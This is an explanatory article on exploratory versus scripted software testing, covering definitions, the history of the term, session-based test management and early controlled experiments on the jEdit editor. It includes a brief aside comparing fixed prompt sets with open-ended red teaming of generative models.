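# Exploratory and scripted software testing, and what the comparison teaches about probing generative AI models

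## Software testing and the two approaches compared

Software testing means running a program to find out where it goes wrong. Much of it is still manual, with a person giving the program input and examining the output. In scripted testing, which research papers usually call test-case-based testing, the tester runs test cases that someone designed and wrote down beforehand. In exploratory testing, one person learns about the program, designs tests and runs them at the same time, so each result shapes the next test. Practitioners have argued about the two approaches since the 1980s, and researchers have compared them in controlled experiments since 2007.

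Both approaches can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible tests. In *Testing Computer Software*, Kaner, Falk and Nguyen describe a program that only adds two numbers of one or two digits each. There are 199 such numbers, from −99 to 99, which makes 39,601 pairs, not counting input edited with the backspace key. They pick eight pairs to test. In the 2011 edition of Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, a program of 10 to 20 statements, with a loop that runs up to 20 times, can have about 100 trillion paths through it. Testing one every five minutes would take roughly a billion years. Testers therefore have to choose which tests to run, and the two approaches differ in when they choose and how much they know by then.

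### A fault in a save function

A fault is a mistake in a program, and a failure is wrong behaviour that someone can observe from outside. For example, when a user presses Save in a simple text editor, the program might compare the text on the screen with the copy on the disk and skip the writing if nothing has changed. If the programmer compared only the lengths of the two texts, the program has a fault. A user who opens a file containing the word "cat", changes it to "dog" and saves will see the message "Saved" but find "cat" in the file the next morning, which is a failure. Most of the time the fault does no harm, and it can stay in the program for years without causing a failure if nobody makes an edit that leaves the length of the text unchanged.

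Writers on testing use "fault", "failure" and "defect" in different ways. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a guide to software engineering, lists fault, failure and error among the many terms in circulation. In ASTQB's *Fundamentals of Testing*, study material for a tester's certificate, "defect" means the cause in the software. The experiments use the word differently. In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) define a defect as incorrect behaviour that a tester reports after seeing a failure. If one fault causes several failures in a session, they count one defect. For example, if the same fault makes a program lose "dog" and then "1999", the tester has found one defect. Their experiment doesn't cover debugging, which is finding and repairing the faulty code.

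Researchers sometimes put the faulty comparison into the editor on purpose, as a seeded defect, so that they know what there is to find. Nobody knows how many faults an ordinary program contains, so without seeding a researcher can say that one tester found more than another, but not what share of the total either found.

A test case is a written test that gives inputs, steps and the expected result. To expose the fault, a test case could tell the tester to open a file that contains "cat", replace the word with "dog", save and close the file, then reopen it. The expected result is "dog". *The Art of Software Testing* gives a psychological reason for writing down the expected result in advance: people half want the program to work, so without a written answer they are apt to accept a wrong one that looks plausible.

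An oracle is whatever a tester uses to tell a right result from a wrong one. In a scripted test case, the oracle is the written expected result. A tester working without a script might rely on the ordinary expectation that a file comes back unchanged. In *Updating to BBST 4.0* (2016), his notes on revising a software testing course, Cem Kaner argues that the main problem with oracles is that they are incomplete. Each one directs the tester's attention to only one or a few aspects of the program. A tester who checks that "dog" came back may not notice that the blank line at the end of the file has gone. Kaner concludes that testers never learn that a program passed a test, only that it did not fail in the way they were looking for.

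### The same function, tested twice

Suppose the editor has another fault as well. A warning should appear when the user saves a new document under the name of an existing file, and the programmer forgot to write that part. A test designer who has read the specification, but has not yet seen the program, writes four test cases, and a tester runs them:

| Steps | Expected result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
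| Type "cat" in a new document, save it as "pets", close and reopen | "cat" | As expected |
| Add an "s", save, close and reopen | "cats" | As expected |
| Save again without changing anything, close and reopen | "cats" | As expected |
| Start a new document and save it as "pets" | A warning that the file exists | No warning |

The last case reveals the missing warning. The other three find nothing, although together they run every line of the save function, including the lines that skip the writing. Coverage is the share of a system's functions, code or possible inputs that testing has exercised. Line coverage here is 100 per cent, but the length fault remains.

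The bug survived because the designer assumed that changing "cat" to "cats" would represent edits in general. Kaner and colleagues recommend running only one of two tests if you expect the same result from both. Testers have to do this when there are 39,601 pairs of numbers to choose from. But the method works only as well as the designer's guess about which tests are alike, and this designer guessed before seeing the program run.

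An exploratory tester tries the same editor without a script. She types "cat", saves, adds an "s", and saves again, and both saves work. She happens to have the list of files open beside the editor, and notices that the file's modification time stays the same when she saves without changing anything. She infers that the editor skips writing the file when the text hasn't changed, and wonders how it detects changes. She changes "cats" to "bats" and saves. The editor displays "Saved", but the modification time stays the same, and when she reopens the file it still contains "cats". She tries "dogs", which is also lost, and then "kittens", which is saved. After half an hour she can report that the editor never saves edits that leave the length of the text unchanged. She has not thought to test saving a document under a name already in use.

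The example is invented, and another could easily favor either tester. The test designer might have thought to include an edit that left the length unchanged. The explorer might have left the list of files closed, or misread "cats" as "bats", a mistake that a written expected result guards against.

Researchers need two measures to compare the approaches. Effectiveness is the number of defects an approach finds, and efficiency is the number it finds per hour of work. Suppose a script takes 50 minutes to write and 10 minutes to run, and finds one defect. An exploratory tester also finds one defect, in half an hour. The two approaches are equally effective, but the exploratory tester finds two defects per hour and the script finds one. If the writing time is left out, the script's rate rises to six per hour. Much of what the experiments show therefore depends on whether the researchers counted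 the time spent writing scripts.

Scripted tests are also easier to repeat. A regression test is a test repeated after a change to check that what worked before still works. When the programmer reworks the save function, a tester can rerun the four written cases in 10 minutes, while the explorer's tests exist only in her memory and whatever notes she took. *The Art of Software Testing* makes this its main objection to inventing tests on the fly at a terminal. The tests are lost when the session ends, and people tend to avoid the work of reinventing them, so the second round of testing is rarely as rigorous as the first.

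### Where the term came from

Testers improvised long before the practice had a respectable name. Myers described error guessing in 1979, and TMAP's *Error Guessing (EG)*, part of a published test method, describes it as the first documented approach to testing from experience. It resembles exploratory testing less closely than the literature sometimes implies. In the 2011 edition of Myers's book, at least, the tester uses hunches to write a list of situations in which programs tend to break, such as an empty list or a zero in the input, and then writes test cases from it.

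Kaner coined the term "exploratory testing" in the 1980s. James Bach, a consultant who later did much to spread it, writes in Satisfice's *Exploratory Testing* that the statistician John Tukey's phrase "exploratory data analysis" inspired it. Sources disagree on the year. In *History of Definitions of ET* (2015), Bach dates the first known use to 1988, in the first edition of *Testing Computer Software*, but adds that, according to Kaner, some of the text dates from 1983. Michael Bolton, another consultant, dates the term to 1983 in DevelopSense's *Where Do You Want To Go Today?* (2015), a talk he describes as a personal memoir. Other accounts give 1984. Afzal and colleagues credit Kaner and Bach jointly, which must be a mistake, since Bach says he did not coin the term. Kaner probably wrote it around 1983 and first published it in 1988.

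At first, "exploratory tests" simply meant trying whatever came to mind. In a later edition of their book, Kaner and colleagues run their planned tests on the adding program, and the computer locks up as soon as they enter negative numbers. A program in that state will soon change, so any new test series might be obsolete by the next version. They therefore stop planning and turn to exploratory tests, with the firm instruction to write down what they do and what happens. Planned and improvised tests belong to the same cycle of work here, and the improvised ones are used when planning is not worth the effort.

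In 1993, Bach gave a conference talk about his observation that testers who followed no explicit script were better at finding bugs than those who did. He began working with Kaner in 1995, and the next year he designed what he describes as the first class devoted to exploratory testing. Both belong to what became the context-driven school, whose members hold that no practice is best for every project and that testers should fit their methods to the project they are working on. By the time of Kaner's (2006) conference keynote, *The Nature of Exploratory Testing*, exploratory testing had grown from a technique into a style of working in which the individual tester is free to decide what to do next and is responsible for the value of the result.

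Kaner's case against scripts in that talk rests on a comparison with factories. An inspector on a production line checks every copy of a product for the same well-understood errors, so a fixed procedure suits the job. A fault in a program, by contrast, is in every copy, so the tester examines the design for errors that nobody has found yet. The earlier someone writes the tests, the less anyone understands about where the program is likely to break. This is a good argument against relying on old tests to find new faults, but a weaker one against writing tests down at all, since a tester can write a script after exploring. The talk also lists "areas of agreement", which a footnote limits to people who agree with Kaner.

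Bach and his opponents argued mostly from work experience, and neither side offered measurements. Afzal and colleagues mention a 2002 student experiment by Frank Houdek and colleagues, in which ad hoc testing took less effort than systematic techniques and found about as many defects. In 2007, Juha Itkonen and colleagues compared exploratory and scripted testing in a controlled experiment, and other experiments followed.

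### The same choice with generative models

People who probe AI models face a choice much like the one in testing the text editor. A generative model produces text, images or actions in response to a prompt, which is the input a person or another program gives it, often a question or an instruction in ordinary language. An evaluator can run a fixed set of prompts and score the answers by fixed rules, with both the prompts and the rules written in advance. The evaluator can also do open-ended red teaming, which means deliberately probing the model for harmful, unsafe or unintended behaviour and reading each answer before deciding what to type next.

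Software engineers have spent nearly two decades measuring what testers gain and lose with exploratory and scripted testing, and people who probe models shouldn't have to relearn it all. But the experiments were on ordinary programs. An editor with the length fault loses "bats" every time, anyone can say what the file should contain, and correcting one line fixes it. A model may answer a prompt well and then answer the same prompt badly a minute later, and reasonable people may disagree about which answer was the good one. It is therefore unclear which of the findings still hold when testing a generative model.

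## What makes a test exploratory or scripted

The tester who explored the save function had no written test cases, but that alone doesn't make a test exploratory. The most common short definition of exploratory testing, from *Exploratory Testing Explained* (Bach, 2003), is "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". SWEBOK defines exploratory testing in nearly the same words and adds that testers design and modify the tests in response to evidence, such as how the program has just behaved.

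Bach then restates his definition as a matter of degree. Testing is exploratory to the extent that the tester controls the design of the tests while running them, and uses what she finds to design better ones. His scale runs from testing prescribed in every detail to testing in which every idea comes up on the spot. Almost all testing by people falls somewhere in between.

In January 2006, ten specialists, including Bach, Bolton and Kaner, met to discuss exploratory testing. Bach and Bolton (2015) recall in *Exploratory Testing 3.0* that all ten accepted the short definition but few agreed on what it meant. Kaner then proposed a longer one, which others helped edit. The version on Kaner's website includes the freedom and responsibility he stressed in his 2006 talk. In it, the tester also treats learning, test design, execution and the interpretation of results as mutually supportive activities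 that run in parallel throughout the project.

The short and long definitions don't quite agree, though Bolton commented there that they are meant to. A careless tester who learns a little as she clicks around meets the short definition but hardly meets the long one, which includes responsibility. Kaner's version also allows more time between learning and testing. A tester who reads the manual on Monday and runs tests on Tuesday is exploring, provided she can go back to the manual if Tuesday's tests fail.

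Bolton offers a more practical criterion in DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a critique of the 2007 experiment. He looks at whether the tester or the script controls the next action, and at how quickly new information changes the testing. If the tester with the four written save cases had noticed that the file's modification time stayed the same, she might have reported it, and the designer might have added a case for the next version weeks later, whereas the explorer changed "cats" to "bats" within a minute.

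Control and speed usually go together, but not always. If a colleague sits beside the tester, watches the screen and dictates every step, new information changes the testing within seconds, but the tester decides nothing. Bach and Bolton count only control, so for them she is doing scripted testing, even without a written script. This is consistent, but it depends on who counts as the tester, because the colleague is exploring even though someone else is typing.

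Bach and Bolton then broaden "script" to mean anything outside the tester's choice that influences her testing, including her own biases and ignorance. They conclude that all real testing is exploratory and that the word "exploratory" can be dropped. This definition doesn't help in comparing the two approaches, because every tester has biases and nobody can measure how much they affect a session, though it may be good advice for testers who have stopped thinking. A reader pointed out in the comments that even testing at the exploratory end of the spectrum would then involve scripts, and Bach agreed. An experimenter needs the narrower meaning, instructions prepared before testing, because she can hand those out or withhold them.

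### An approach or a technique

SWEBOK lists exploratory testing as a technique, next to error guessing. Bach, Bolton and Kaner call it an approach, because a tester can apply any technique in an exploratory or scripted way.

Boundary value analysis, for example, means choosing inputs at or near the edges of the permitted range, where faults tend to cluster. Suppose the editor's specification allows file names of up to 64 characters. A test designer writes cases for names of 63, 64 and 65 letters. An explorer tries 64 and 65 plain letters, and the editor correctly accepts the first name and rejects the second. Then she tries 64 accented letters, and the editor rejects the name. It accepts 32 accented letters but rejects 33. She infers that the editor counts bytes and that each accented letter takes up two. Both testers used boundary value analysis, but the explorer used each result to decide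 where to look for the next boundary.

Researchers have accepted that exploratory testing is not itself a technique. Afzal and colleagues told everyone in their experiment, whichever approach they were using, to apply the same three techniques, including boundary value analysis. *Test Better by Exploring* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2015) includes boundary value analysis among the techniques that testers use while exploring. Because a tester can do both at once, it doesn't make sense to ask whether exploratory testing is better than boundary value analysis.

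SWEBOK also groups exploratory testing under "experience-based" techniques. In a reply to a reader on Satisfice, Bach objects that scripted testing draws on experience too. He is surely right, since a designer relies on experience with other programs to decide which edits to write down.

### Ad hoc, random and automated testing

Writers have never clearly separated exploratory testing from ad hoc testing. In *Exploring Exploratory Testing*, Tinkham and Kaner quote an early SWEBOK text that calls exploratory testing the most widely practised technique and says it relies on skill, intuition and experience with similar programs. A later SWEBOK gives almost the same description under "ad hoc" and has a separate entry for exploratory testing.

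Bach writes that he and his colleagues adopted "exploratory" in the early 1990s because people took "ad hoc" to mean careless. For some years he called skilled testing "exploratory" and unskilled testing "ad hoc". Bach and Bolton have since dropped that distinction because they think unskilled testing can still be exploratory, just as unskilled cooking is still cooking. A tester doesn't have to be spontaneous either. She can think for an hour before choosing her next test and still be exploring, although *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the testing firm imbus, includes a definition in which she "spontaneously designs and executes tests".

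Random testing, in its plain form, is neither scripted nor exploratory. A program draws inputs by chance from the range of possible ones. Nobody has written a list of inputs for a person to follow, and the program doesn't use earlier results to choose the next input. Fuzz testing, a form of random testing common in security work, sends invalid or unexpected data to try to expose a weakness.

Both approaches can use automation, as Bolton argues in DevelopSense's *Evolving Understanding About Exploratory Testing* (2008). Using a tool to rerun the four save cases every night is scripted testing. But an explorer might write a short program that makes a thousand random edits, saves each one and lists those the editor lost. She notices that every lost edit left the file's length unchanged, so she changes the program to try longer files. This is still exploratory testing because she decides what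 to test next.

### Five levels from freestyle to fully scripted

Bach's line of 2003, which Bolton reproduces in his DevelopSense talk, has vague scripts, fragmentary test cases, charters and roles between its two ends. *Levels of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2018) replaces these with five levels based on what the tester's charter contains. A charter is a short statement of what a test session should examine, and managers also use charters to track the work. The charters below are invented and all concern the editor's save function.

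| Level | What the tester receives | What the tester decides | Charter or script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | Only the thing to test | Goals, risks, methods, steps and data | "Test the save function." |
| High exploration | One or more broad goals as well | Risks, methods, steps and data | "Find out whether saving keeps users' work safe." |
| Medium exploration | Goals and restrictions, such as risks, priorities, tools or a method | Steps and data, within the restrictions | "Find out whether saving keeps users' work safe. Concentrate on repeated saves. Watch the modification times in the list of files." |
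| Low exploration | Goals, restrictions and steps | Data | The medium charter, plus: "1. Type a text and save it. 2. Change the text and save again. 3. Close and reopen the file. Choose your own texts and changes." |
| Fully scripted | Steps and data | Nothing about which test to run | "1. Type 'cat' in a new document and save it as 'pets'. 2. Add an 's' and save. 3. Close and reopen 'pets'. Expected result: 'cats'." |

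Small differences between the levels can matter a lot. If ten testers receive the low-exploration charter, one of them will probably replace a word with another of the same length and expose the length fault. Running the script will never expose it, however often they repeat it.

The expected result in the last row is an addition to the definition by Ghazi and colleagues, in which a fully scripted test specifies only steps and data. Without an expected result, the tester still has to judge whether the program has failed. In *The Value of Checklists and the Danger of Scripts*, Kaner (2008) writes that a script specifies the starting conditions, the operations, the expected results and the comparisons to make, but argues that no script can specify them completely. Few testers could name every process running on their computer, let alone its version, and written expected results are as incomplete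 as any other oracle. A person following the script above might also notice something it doesn't tell them to check, such as the editor erasing the clipboard. Human testing can therefore approach the fully scripted level but is unlikely to reach it.

*Exploratory Testing: One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an earlier version of the paper by Ghazi and colleagues, gives real charters for adoptable storage, a feature that lets a device use a memory card as internal storage. The high-exploration charter has a single goal, to verify adoptable storage. The medium one has four goals, such as testing cards of different speeds and sizes, and suggests starting from known problems. The low one adds a list of equipment, a warning that data must not be lost, and five steps that start with inserting the card. A full script would also specify the content to copy.

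The researchers based the types of charter on ones already in use in industry, and discussed them with 20 people at four companies in Sweden. At two of the companies, participants rewrote an existing test case at the different levels. Ghazi and colleagues report that people quickly grasped the differences. They didn't count the defects found at each level, so the study gives testers a useful vocabulary but doesn't measure what each level achieves. *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to divide testing time among the levels, but it doesn't measure what each level achieves either.

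### Hard cases

**A tester follows a checklist but departs from it when something looks odd.** Kaner insists that a checklist isn't a script, because it lists things to consider and leaves the tester to decide what to do about them. He illustrates this with a 1970s experiment in which rats learned to escape a shock by running through a door. Healthy rats looked for the door wherever they started. Rats with a particular brain lesion learned a sequence of turns ending in a jump, and when they started from a different place, several performed the whole sequence and jumped into a wall. The experiment illustrates the distinction well, but it isn't evidence about software testers.

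By Bolton's criterion, the tester is exploring as soon as she is free to leave the list. If nothing looks odd, though, she may do exactly what a scripted tester would, and an observer couldn't tell the difference. Ghazi and colleagues assign levels by the document a tester receives, so leaving the list doesn't change her level, and a researcher who knows only her level doesn't know how she worked.

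A person who improvises tests for an hour and finds no failures may still be exploring if her results affect which tests she runs next. For example, she might see that saving works with short files and move on to long ones. If she instead types whatever comes to mind and barely looks at the screen, she learns nothing, and by Bach's 2003 definition she is hardly exploring. By his later definition with Bolton, she is exploring because she is in control, though she is doing it badly.

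**A program picks its next input from the last output.** Suppose a program looks for the longest file name that the editor accepts. It tries 1,000 characters, then 500 if the editor refuses, and keeps halving the gap. Each result changes the next test within milliseconds, so the program meets the short definition if narrowing a range counts as learning. It doesn't meet Kaner's definition, which requires a free and responsible tester. Bach and Bolton would call this checking, which means applying fixed decision rules to specific observations. The programmer chose the rule before the first test ran. That hardly matters for finding the length limit, but the program would miss a file that the editor corrupted, because it checks only whether the editor accepted the name.

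**An evaluator sends a chatbot 50 fixed prompts in order and can ask any follow-up questions after each answer.** Her fixed prompts are scripted and her follow-ups are exploratory. Itkonen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in ordinary software testing, where the tester has a list of features to cover but tests each one freely. If the third answer reveals a weakness, the evaluator can pursue it at once, but she can't rewrite the fourth prompt. None of the five levels fits this test well. In those levels, a charter fixes the steps before it fixes the data, whereas she has the exact words of her first step and no instructions for the second.

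### Two points on a scale

An experiment with one exploratory and one scripted group compares two points on this scale, which need not be its ends. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, the explorers received what the paper calls a vague charter, with a list of functions to test and an instruction to take the user's point of view. They also had instructions about which techniques to use. By the definitions of Ghazi and colleagues, that is medium exploration, which is more constrained than freestyle.

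The scripted group was some distance from the fully scripted end of the range. Its members wrote their own test cases and ran them within the same 90-minute session, which is very different from running a script that a stranger wrote a year earlier.

The comparison therefore can't show how freestyle testing would compare with following a stranger's script, or what happens at levels of freedom between the two that the researchers chose. Testers might find more defects with every increase in freedom, or they might do best with a few restrictions. To find out, researchers would need at least a third group, for example one that received steps but chose its own data.

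## How session-based testing keeps a record of unscripted work

In 2000, Jonathan Bach and his brother James were leading a team of exploratory testers for a demanding client. The team did whatever testing the client needed at short notice, such as following up rumours, reproducing difficult problems and covering areas that fell between the client's other test teams. Jonathan Bach (2000) explains in *Session-Based Test Management* that he needed to know every day what the team had tested, what it had found and what it should test next. A manager of scripted testers can count completed test cases, but his team had none, so he had to ask. Some testers gave him detailed notes, some told exciting stories about bugs, and some said little more than that they had tested stuff.

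Other companies had the same trouble. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) cites a 2005 case study of three software companies in which the main shortcomings of exploratory testing included difficulty managing coverage and tracking the work.

The brothers' answer was session-based test management, which they developed at Hewlett-Packard. It divides testing into sessions, each of which produces a written report. James Bach writes on Satisfice, his company's website, that the method manages testers by their activities. He thinks managing them by the documents and other artifacts they produce damages their craft and morale.

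### From charter to debriefing

Each session starts with a charter, which might be to analyse a function, look for a particular problem or check a set of fixes. The session is a block of testing, normally about 90 minutes long, without email, meetings, chatting or telephone calls. A short session lasts around 45 minutes and a long one around two hours, though Jonathan Bach didn't time them strictly. He expected each tester to complete about three sessions on a typical day. A tester can suspend a session if a programmer needs her help, and she should abandon it if she can't make progress. If she comes across an important problem outside the charter, she may pursue it.

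She then fills in a session sheet, a text file with fixed headings. It lists the charter, her name, the starting time, a breakdown of how she spent the session and the names of any data files. Her notes, the bugs and the issues follow. Bugs are concerns about the product, while issues are questions or problems about the testing or the project.

In the debriefing, the manager goes through the sheet with the tester until both are clear about what happened, and coaches her where she needs it. New testers have a debriefing as soon as possible after each session, while experienced ones may cover several sessions at once. The agenda has five topics, whose initials spell PROOF. Here are some answers that the tester who explored the text editor's save function might give:

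| Topic | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Past | What happened during the session? | "I made different edits, saved them and watched the file's modification time." |
| Results | What did the session achieve? | "The editor loses any edit that leaves the length of the text unchanged." |
| Obstacles | What got in the way of good testing? | "I didn't have the specification." |
| Outlook | What still needs to be done? | "Very long files, and saving to a full disk." |
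| Feelings | How does the tester feel about it? | "Uneasy. If they got this wrong, what else did they get wrong?" |

A manager who knows the specification may notice that the tester hasn't tried saving a document under a name already in use, and can write a charter to test it. This gives the team another chance to find the missing warning that the tester overlooked while exploring.

The brothers also wrote a program that turns all the sheets into tables. It runs about eighty checks on each sheet, such as whether a data file the tester names is in the right folder. Charters carry keywords from a fixed list, such as the name of a menu, so the program can add up the work by product area as well as by tester and day. A search tool takes about five seconds to find every sheet that mentions a given dialog box, which helps when a client asks to see the raw notes behind a summary.

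The team kept a folder, which it called the hopper, of sheets with only the charter filled in. Testers who finished a session picked their next one from it. When the client asked for extra work, Jonathan Bach could show them the hopper and ask which of the waiting sessions the new work should come before.

### Where the time goes

Testers estimate the share of each session they spent on three tasks. Test design and execution means examining the product and looking for problems. Bug investigation and reporting starts when the tester sees something that might be a problem. Session setup covers everything that makes the other two possible, such as configuring equipment, reading manuals and writing the sheet.

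The estimates are meant to show what interrupts testing. If a test is running while the tester investigates a bug, she counts the time as testing. A sheet with 50 per cent testing and 50 per cent bug investigation therefore roughly means that she could have tested twice as much with fewer bugs in the product.

Testers also report how much of their work was "on charter" and how much was "on opportunity", or testing that didn't fit the charter. A high share of opportunity work may mean that the charters cover the wrong things, or that a tester keeps straying from them.

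Time outside sessions needs no report from anyone. The calculation assumes that a working day would hold 5.333 sessions if testers did nothing else, which is eight hours divided by 90 minutes. Five testers could then complete at most about 27 sessions in a day. If they complete ten, the other 17 sessions' worth of time went on something else. Jonathan Bach gives the figures for two months of his own team's work:

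| Use of working time | Share |
|---|---|
| Outside sessions, including meetings, email and debriefings | 61% |
| Test design and execution | 28% |
| Bug investigation and session setup together | 10% |
| Opportunity testing | 1% |

The team spent 39 per cent of its time in sessions, or about two sessions per tester per day. Jonathan Bach had expected three, and he concluded that some continuing obstacle was keeping the testers from working at full capacity. Bugs and setup took only a tenth of the time, so even a flawless product that needed no setup would have freed less than an hour a day. Most of the loss was outside the sessions. The table doesn't show whether meetings, email or something else was to blame, but without it a manager might have blamed the product or the testers.

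Three sessions a day would still have left 44 per cent of the day for other work. A manager who plans on eight hours of testing a day from each tester will greatly overestimate how much testing gets done, even when everything goes well.

The same counts help with planning. In Jonathan Bach's example, the team can fit in about 200 more sessions over the four weeks before the product ships. The product has 25 major areas, and the programmers deliver two builds, or new versions, each week. That makes eight builds with about 25 sessions each, enough to give every area one session per build. If the manager wants a second session for five risky areas in a build, five other areas will get none.

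At the team's actual rate of two sessions per tester per day, completing 200 sessions in 20 working days would take five testers. If they could get back to three a day each, they would complete 300, or about 12 more per build. A manager could show that figure to the people who schedule the meetings.

### A sample session sheet

The article prints one of Jonathan Bach's own sheets, from a short session on the afternoon of 30 May 2000. The charter for testing a mapping program reads: "Analyze MapMaker's View menu functionality and report on areas of potential risk." The keywords record the operating system, the menu and two testing strategies. By Ghazi and colleagues' definitions, this session is close to high exploration because the charter sets a goal and leaves the steps and data to the tester.

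He writes in his notes that he touched every menu item but concentrated on zooming, with various combinations of map elements on display. He lists the items, including 14 zoom levels, and then five risks, including that some function may fail at a particular zoom level and that a user might insert an old version of the map CD.

He reports three bugs. At the level where street names appear, the program asks for the second CD even if it is already in the drive. When the user zooms in quickly, the street names don't appear. The program is also unstable when the CD drive is slow or the computer is short of video memory, a bug he was still investigating and hadn't yet entered in the bug database.

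The two issues are about oracles. The tester doesn't know which details the map should show at each zoom level, or how the locator map is supposed to work. Someone writing test cases for this menu would have had to settle both questions before filling in the expected results. The tester could start exploring without the answers, and the manager learns from the sheet that they are missing.

He puts test design and execution at 65 per cent, bug investigation at 25 and setup at 20, which adds up to 110. The rule for simultaneous tasks can't explain this, because it is meant to stop testers from counting the same minutes twice. Either none of the eighty checks covered the total, or this sheet never went through them. The error hardly matters by itself, since scaling the figures to add up to 100 lowers the share for testing from 65 to 59 per cent, or about three minutes of a 45-minute session.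 But one of the method's inventors made it on the sheet he chose as a model, which suggests that the percentages are rough guesses and that small changes in them mean little.

The sheet is also a poor guide for anyone who wants to repeat the tests, because it doesn't record which combinations of map elements he displayed or in what order he zoomed. The next tester assigned the View menu should read his notes and refine them, so that the outlines and lists of risks improve over time. This partly answers the objection in *The Art of Software Testing* that improvised tests are lost when the session ends, since the notes preserve the tester's ideas even though most of the individual tests are lost.

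### How the record can mislead

Jonathan Bach acknowledges several weaknesses. A persuasive tester could slant the sheets and mislead the manager about the work during the debriefing. A confused or biased manager can also distort the figures. Even when everyone is honest, people may misunderstand the reporting rules, and some testers get far more done in a session than others.

The record depends heavily on the debriefings. When the brothers went without them, the sheets became poor and the measures meaningless. Testers also drift towards whatever they find fun to test if nobody discusses the work with them. But debriefings take up the manager's time, and so do the tables, which became so numerous that the brothers felt overwhelmed. Jonathan Bach calls the burden on the manager probably their most important finding, and suggests that senior testers could debrief junior ones.

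A colleague worried that senior testers would balk at the paperwork. He concedes that good testing doesn't strictly need all this structure, but recommends the method when accountability is especially important.

One of his rules makes departures from the plan harder to count, a problem he doesn't discuss. If a tester spends almost the whole session on opportunity testing, the manager rewrites the charter to match what she did and saves the original for another session. The sheet then describes her work correctly, but the totals don't count it as opportunity testing. The team's figure of 1 per cent for such testing may therefore be too low, and a manager can't rely on it to judge how often exploration overturns the plan.

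A count of sessions also measures effort, which is only loosely related to coverage. Two areas with one session each look alike in the tables, even if one tester tried forty things and the other spent most of her time trying to reproduce a crash. James Lyndsay and Niel van Eeden (2003) tried to fix this in *Adventures in Session-Based Testing*, their account of introducing sessions at a British company. They kept the session as a unit of time and added "test points", units of work that describe the testing tasks to carry out, so a manager can see how much of the planned work a session completed. Someone still has to choose the test points, and a list written too early may miss the same things as a script written too early.

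### Reports from practice

Lyndsay and van Eeden were pleased with the results. According to Itkonen and Mäntylä's summary, the manager could see and measure the testing, the testers felt in control of their work, and the programmers and testers trusted each other more. The product became more stable and had fewer outstanding defects.

The first group of results is more convincing, because the company had previously tested ad hoc and the manager would have learned more from almost any regular report. The improvement in the product is harder to attribute to sessions. According to the paper, the better test results also helped justify changes throughout development, and those changes could have made the product more stable regardless of what the testers did.

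Wood and James (2003) thought testers of medical software spent too much effort on paperwork, repetition and covering requirements, and too little on finding defects. They proposed adding exploratory sessions to the standard methods and found the sessions effective, especially when the testers were independent of the people who had developed and verified the product. They recommended sessions mainly for software that people interact with heavily and whose results a tester can confirm quickly.

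David James of HEI's medical division makes larger claims in a talk abstract, *Squeezing Bugs out of Mission-Critical Software with Session-Based Testing*. HEI's products must meet process rules set by regulators. Drawing on eight studies, James reports that finding a defect through sessions costs a twentieth as much as finding one through formal verification, which checks the product against every requirement. He also reports that sessions held after verification found an average of fifty defects per product that verification had missed.

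Fifty missed defects in a medical product are a good reason to use exploratory testing on it. The cost ratio is less informative, because formal verification also has to produce evidence that every requirement works, which costs money even when there are no defects. Dividing the total cost by the number of defects makes verification look expensive because it counts the cost of that evidence as a cost of finding defects. The abstract also doesn't mention a comparison with a second round of scripted testing by new testers, who might also have found defects that the first round missed.

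*Managing High-Speed Web Testing* (Våga and Amland, 2002) describes the testing of a web publishing system for a large multinational company. The team had two days to test the system before it was due to go live, with no specifications and little earlier testing to build on. The 14 testers were mostly future users of the system, with two days' training in exploratory testing. They explored the system in pairs and reported about 150 defects. The company postponed the launch, spent three months repairing the 65 most critical defects and then released the system with limited functions.

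That is more than five defects per tester per day, or just under three if the training days count as well. But a system that nobody has tested properly is full of defects that are easy to find, and a different approach might have found as many. The case shows that inexperienced people can quickly discover that a product isn't ready. There was no specification to write test cases from, and writing them would have taken much of the time. The case is weaker evidence for session-based management than for exploratory testing, since Våga and Amland set out to try exploring in pairs.

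None of these reports had a control group. People were describing their own projects, and those whose trials failed are less likely to give talks about them. Bach and Lyndsay also worked for firms that sold training in testing.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of session-based management since then either. Several controlled experiments on exploratory testing used 90-minute sessions, but the scripted testers got the same amount of time, so the experiments can't show what the sessions contributed. Evidence on how testers design charters, and on what makes a good one, is also scarce, according to *Checklists to Support Test Charter Design in Exploratory Testing* (2017).

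The brothers designed the method to tell a manager what unscripted testers had done, so defect counts would not show whether it succeeds. Alexander Andelkovic reports a modest success in *Exploratory Session-Based Testing...with a Twist*. His employer, Maquet Critical Care, makes life-critical medical equipment regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, and its external auditors accepted session-based management alongside tests based on requirements. The records therefore satisfied the auditors, but this does not establish their accuracy, which a researcher could check by comparing session sheets with recordings of the testers' screens.

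## What the controlled experiments found

A session sheet shows a manager what an exploratory tester did. To learn what a tester with a script would have found in the same program, researchers have to give both kinds of tester that program and count the defects they find. The three main experiments all used jEdit, an open-source programmers' text editor with more than 80,000 lines of code. Some of its defects were much like those in the invented editor. For example, jEdit added an extra newline to the end of a file when saving, and crashed if the user asked to go to a very high line number.

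### Three experiments on one text editor

In *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, Itkonen (2011) describes the experiment he and his colleagues published in 2007. The 79 participants were students on a software testing course in Helsinki. The researchers picked two sets of jEdit's features, seeded 25 defects in one set and 24 in the other, and left the program's real defects in place. Everyone tested the first set for 90 minutes in a supervised session, half the students with scripts and half by exploring. They then swapped approaches for a second session on the other set.

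The students wrote their own test cases before the sessions, using a copy of jEdit without the seeded defects. They had no time limit and took seven hours on average.

Students found an average of 7.04 defects by exploring and 6.37 with scripts. The p-value was 0.088, so if the two approaches were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9 times in 100. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5 in 100.

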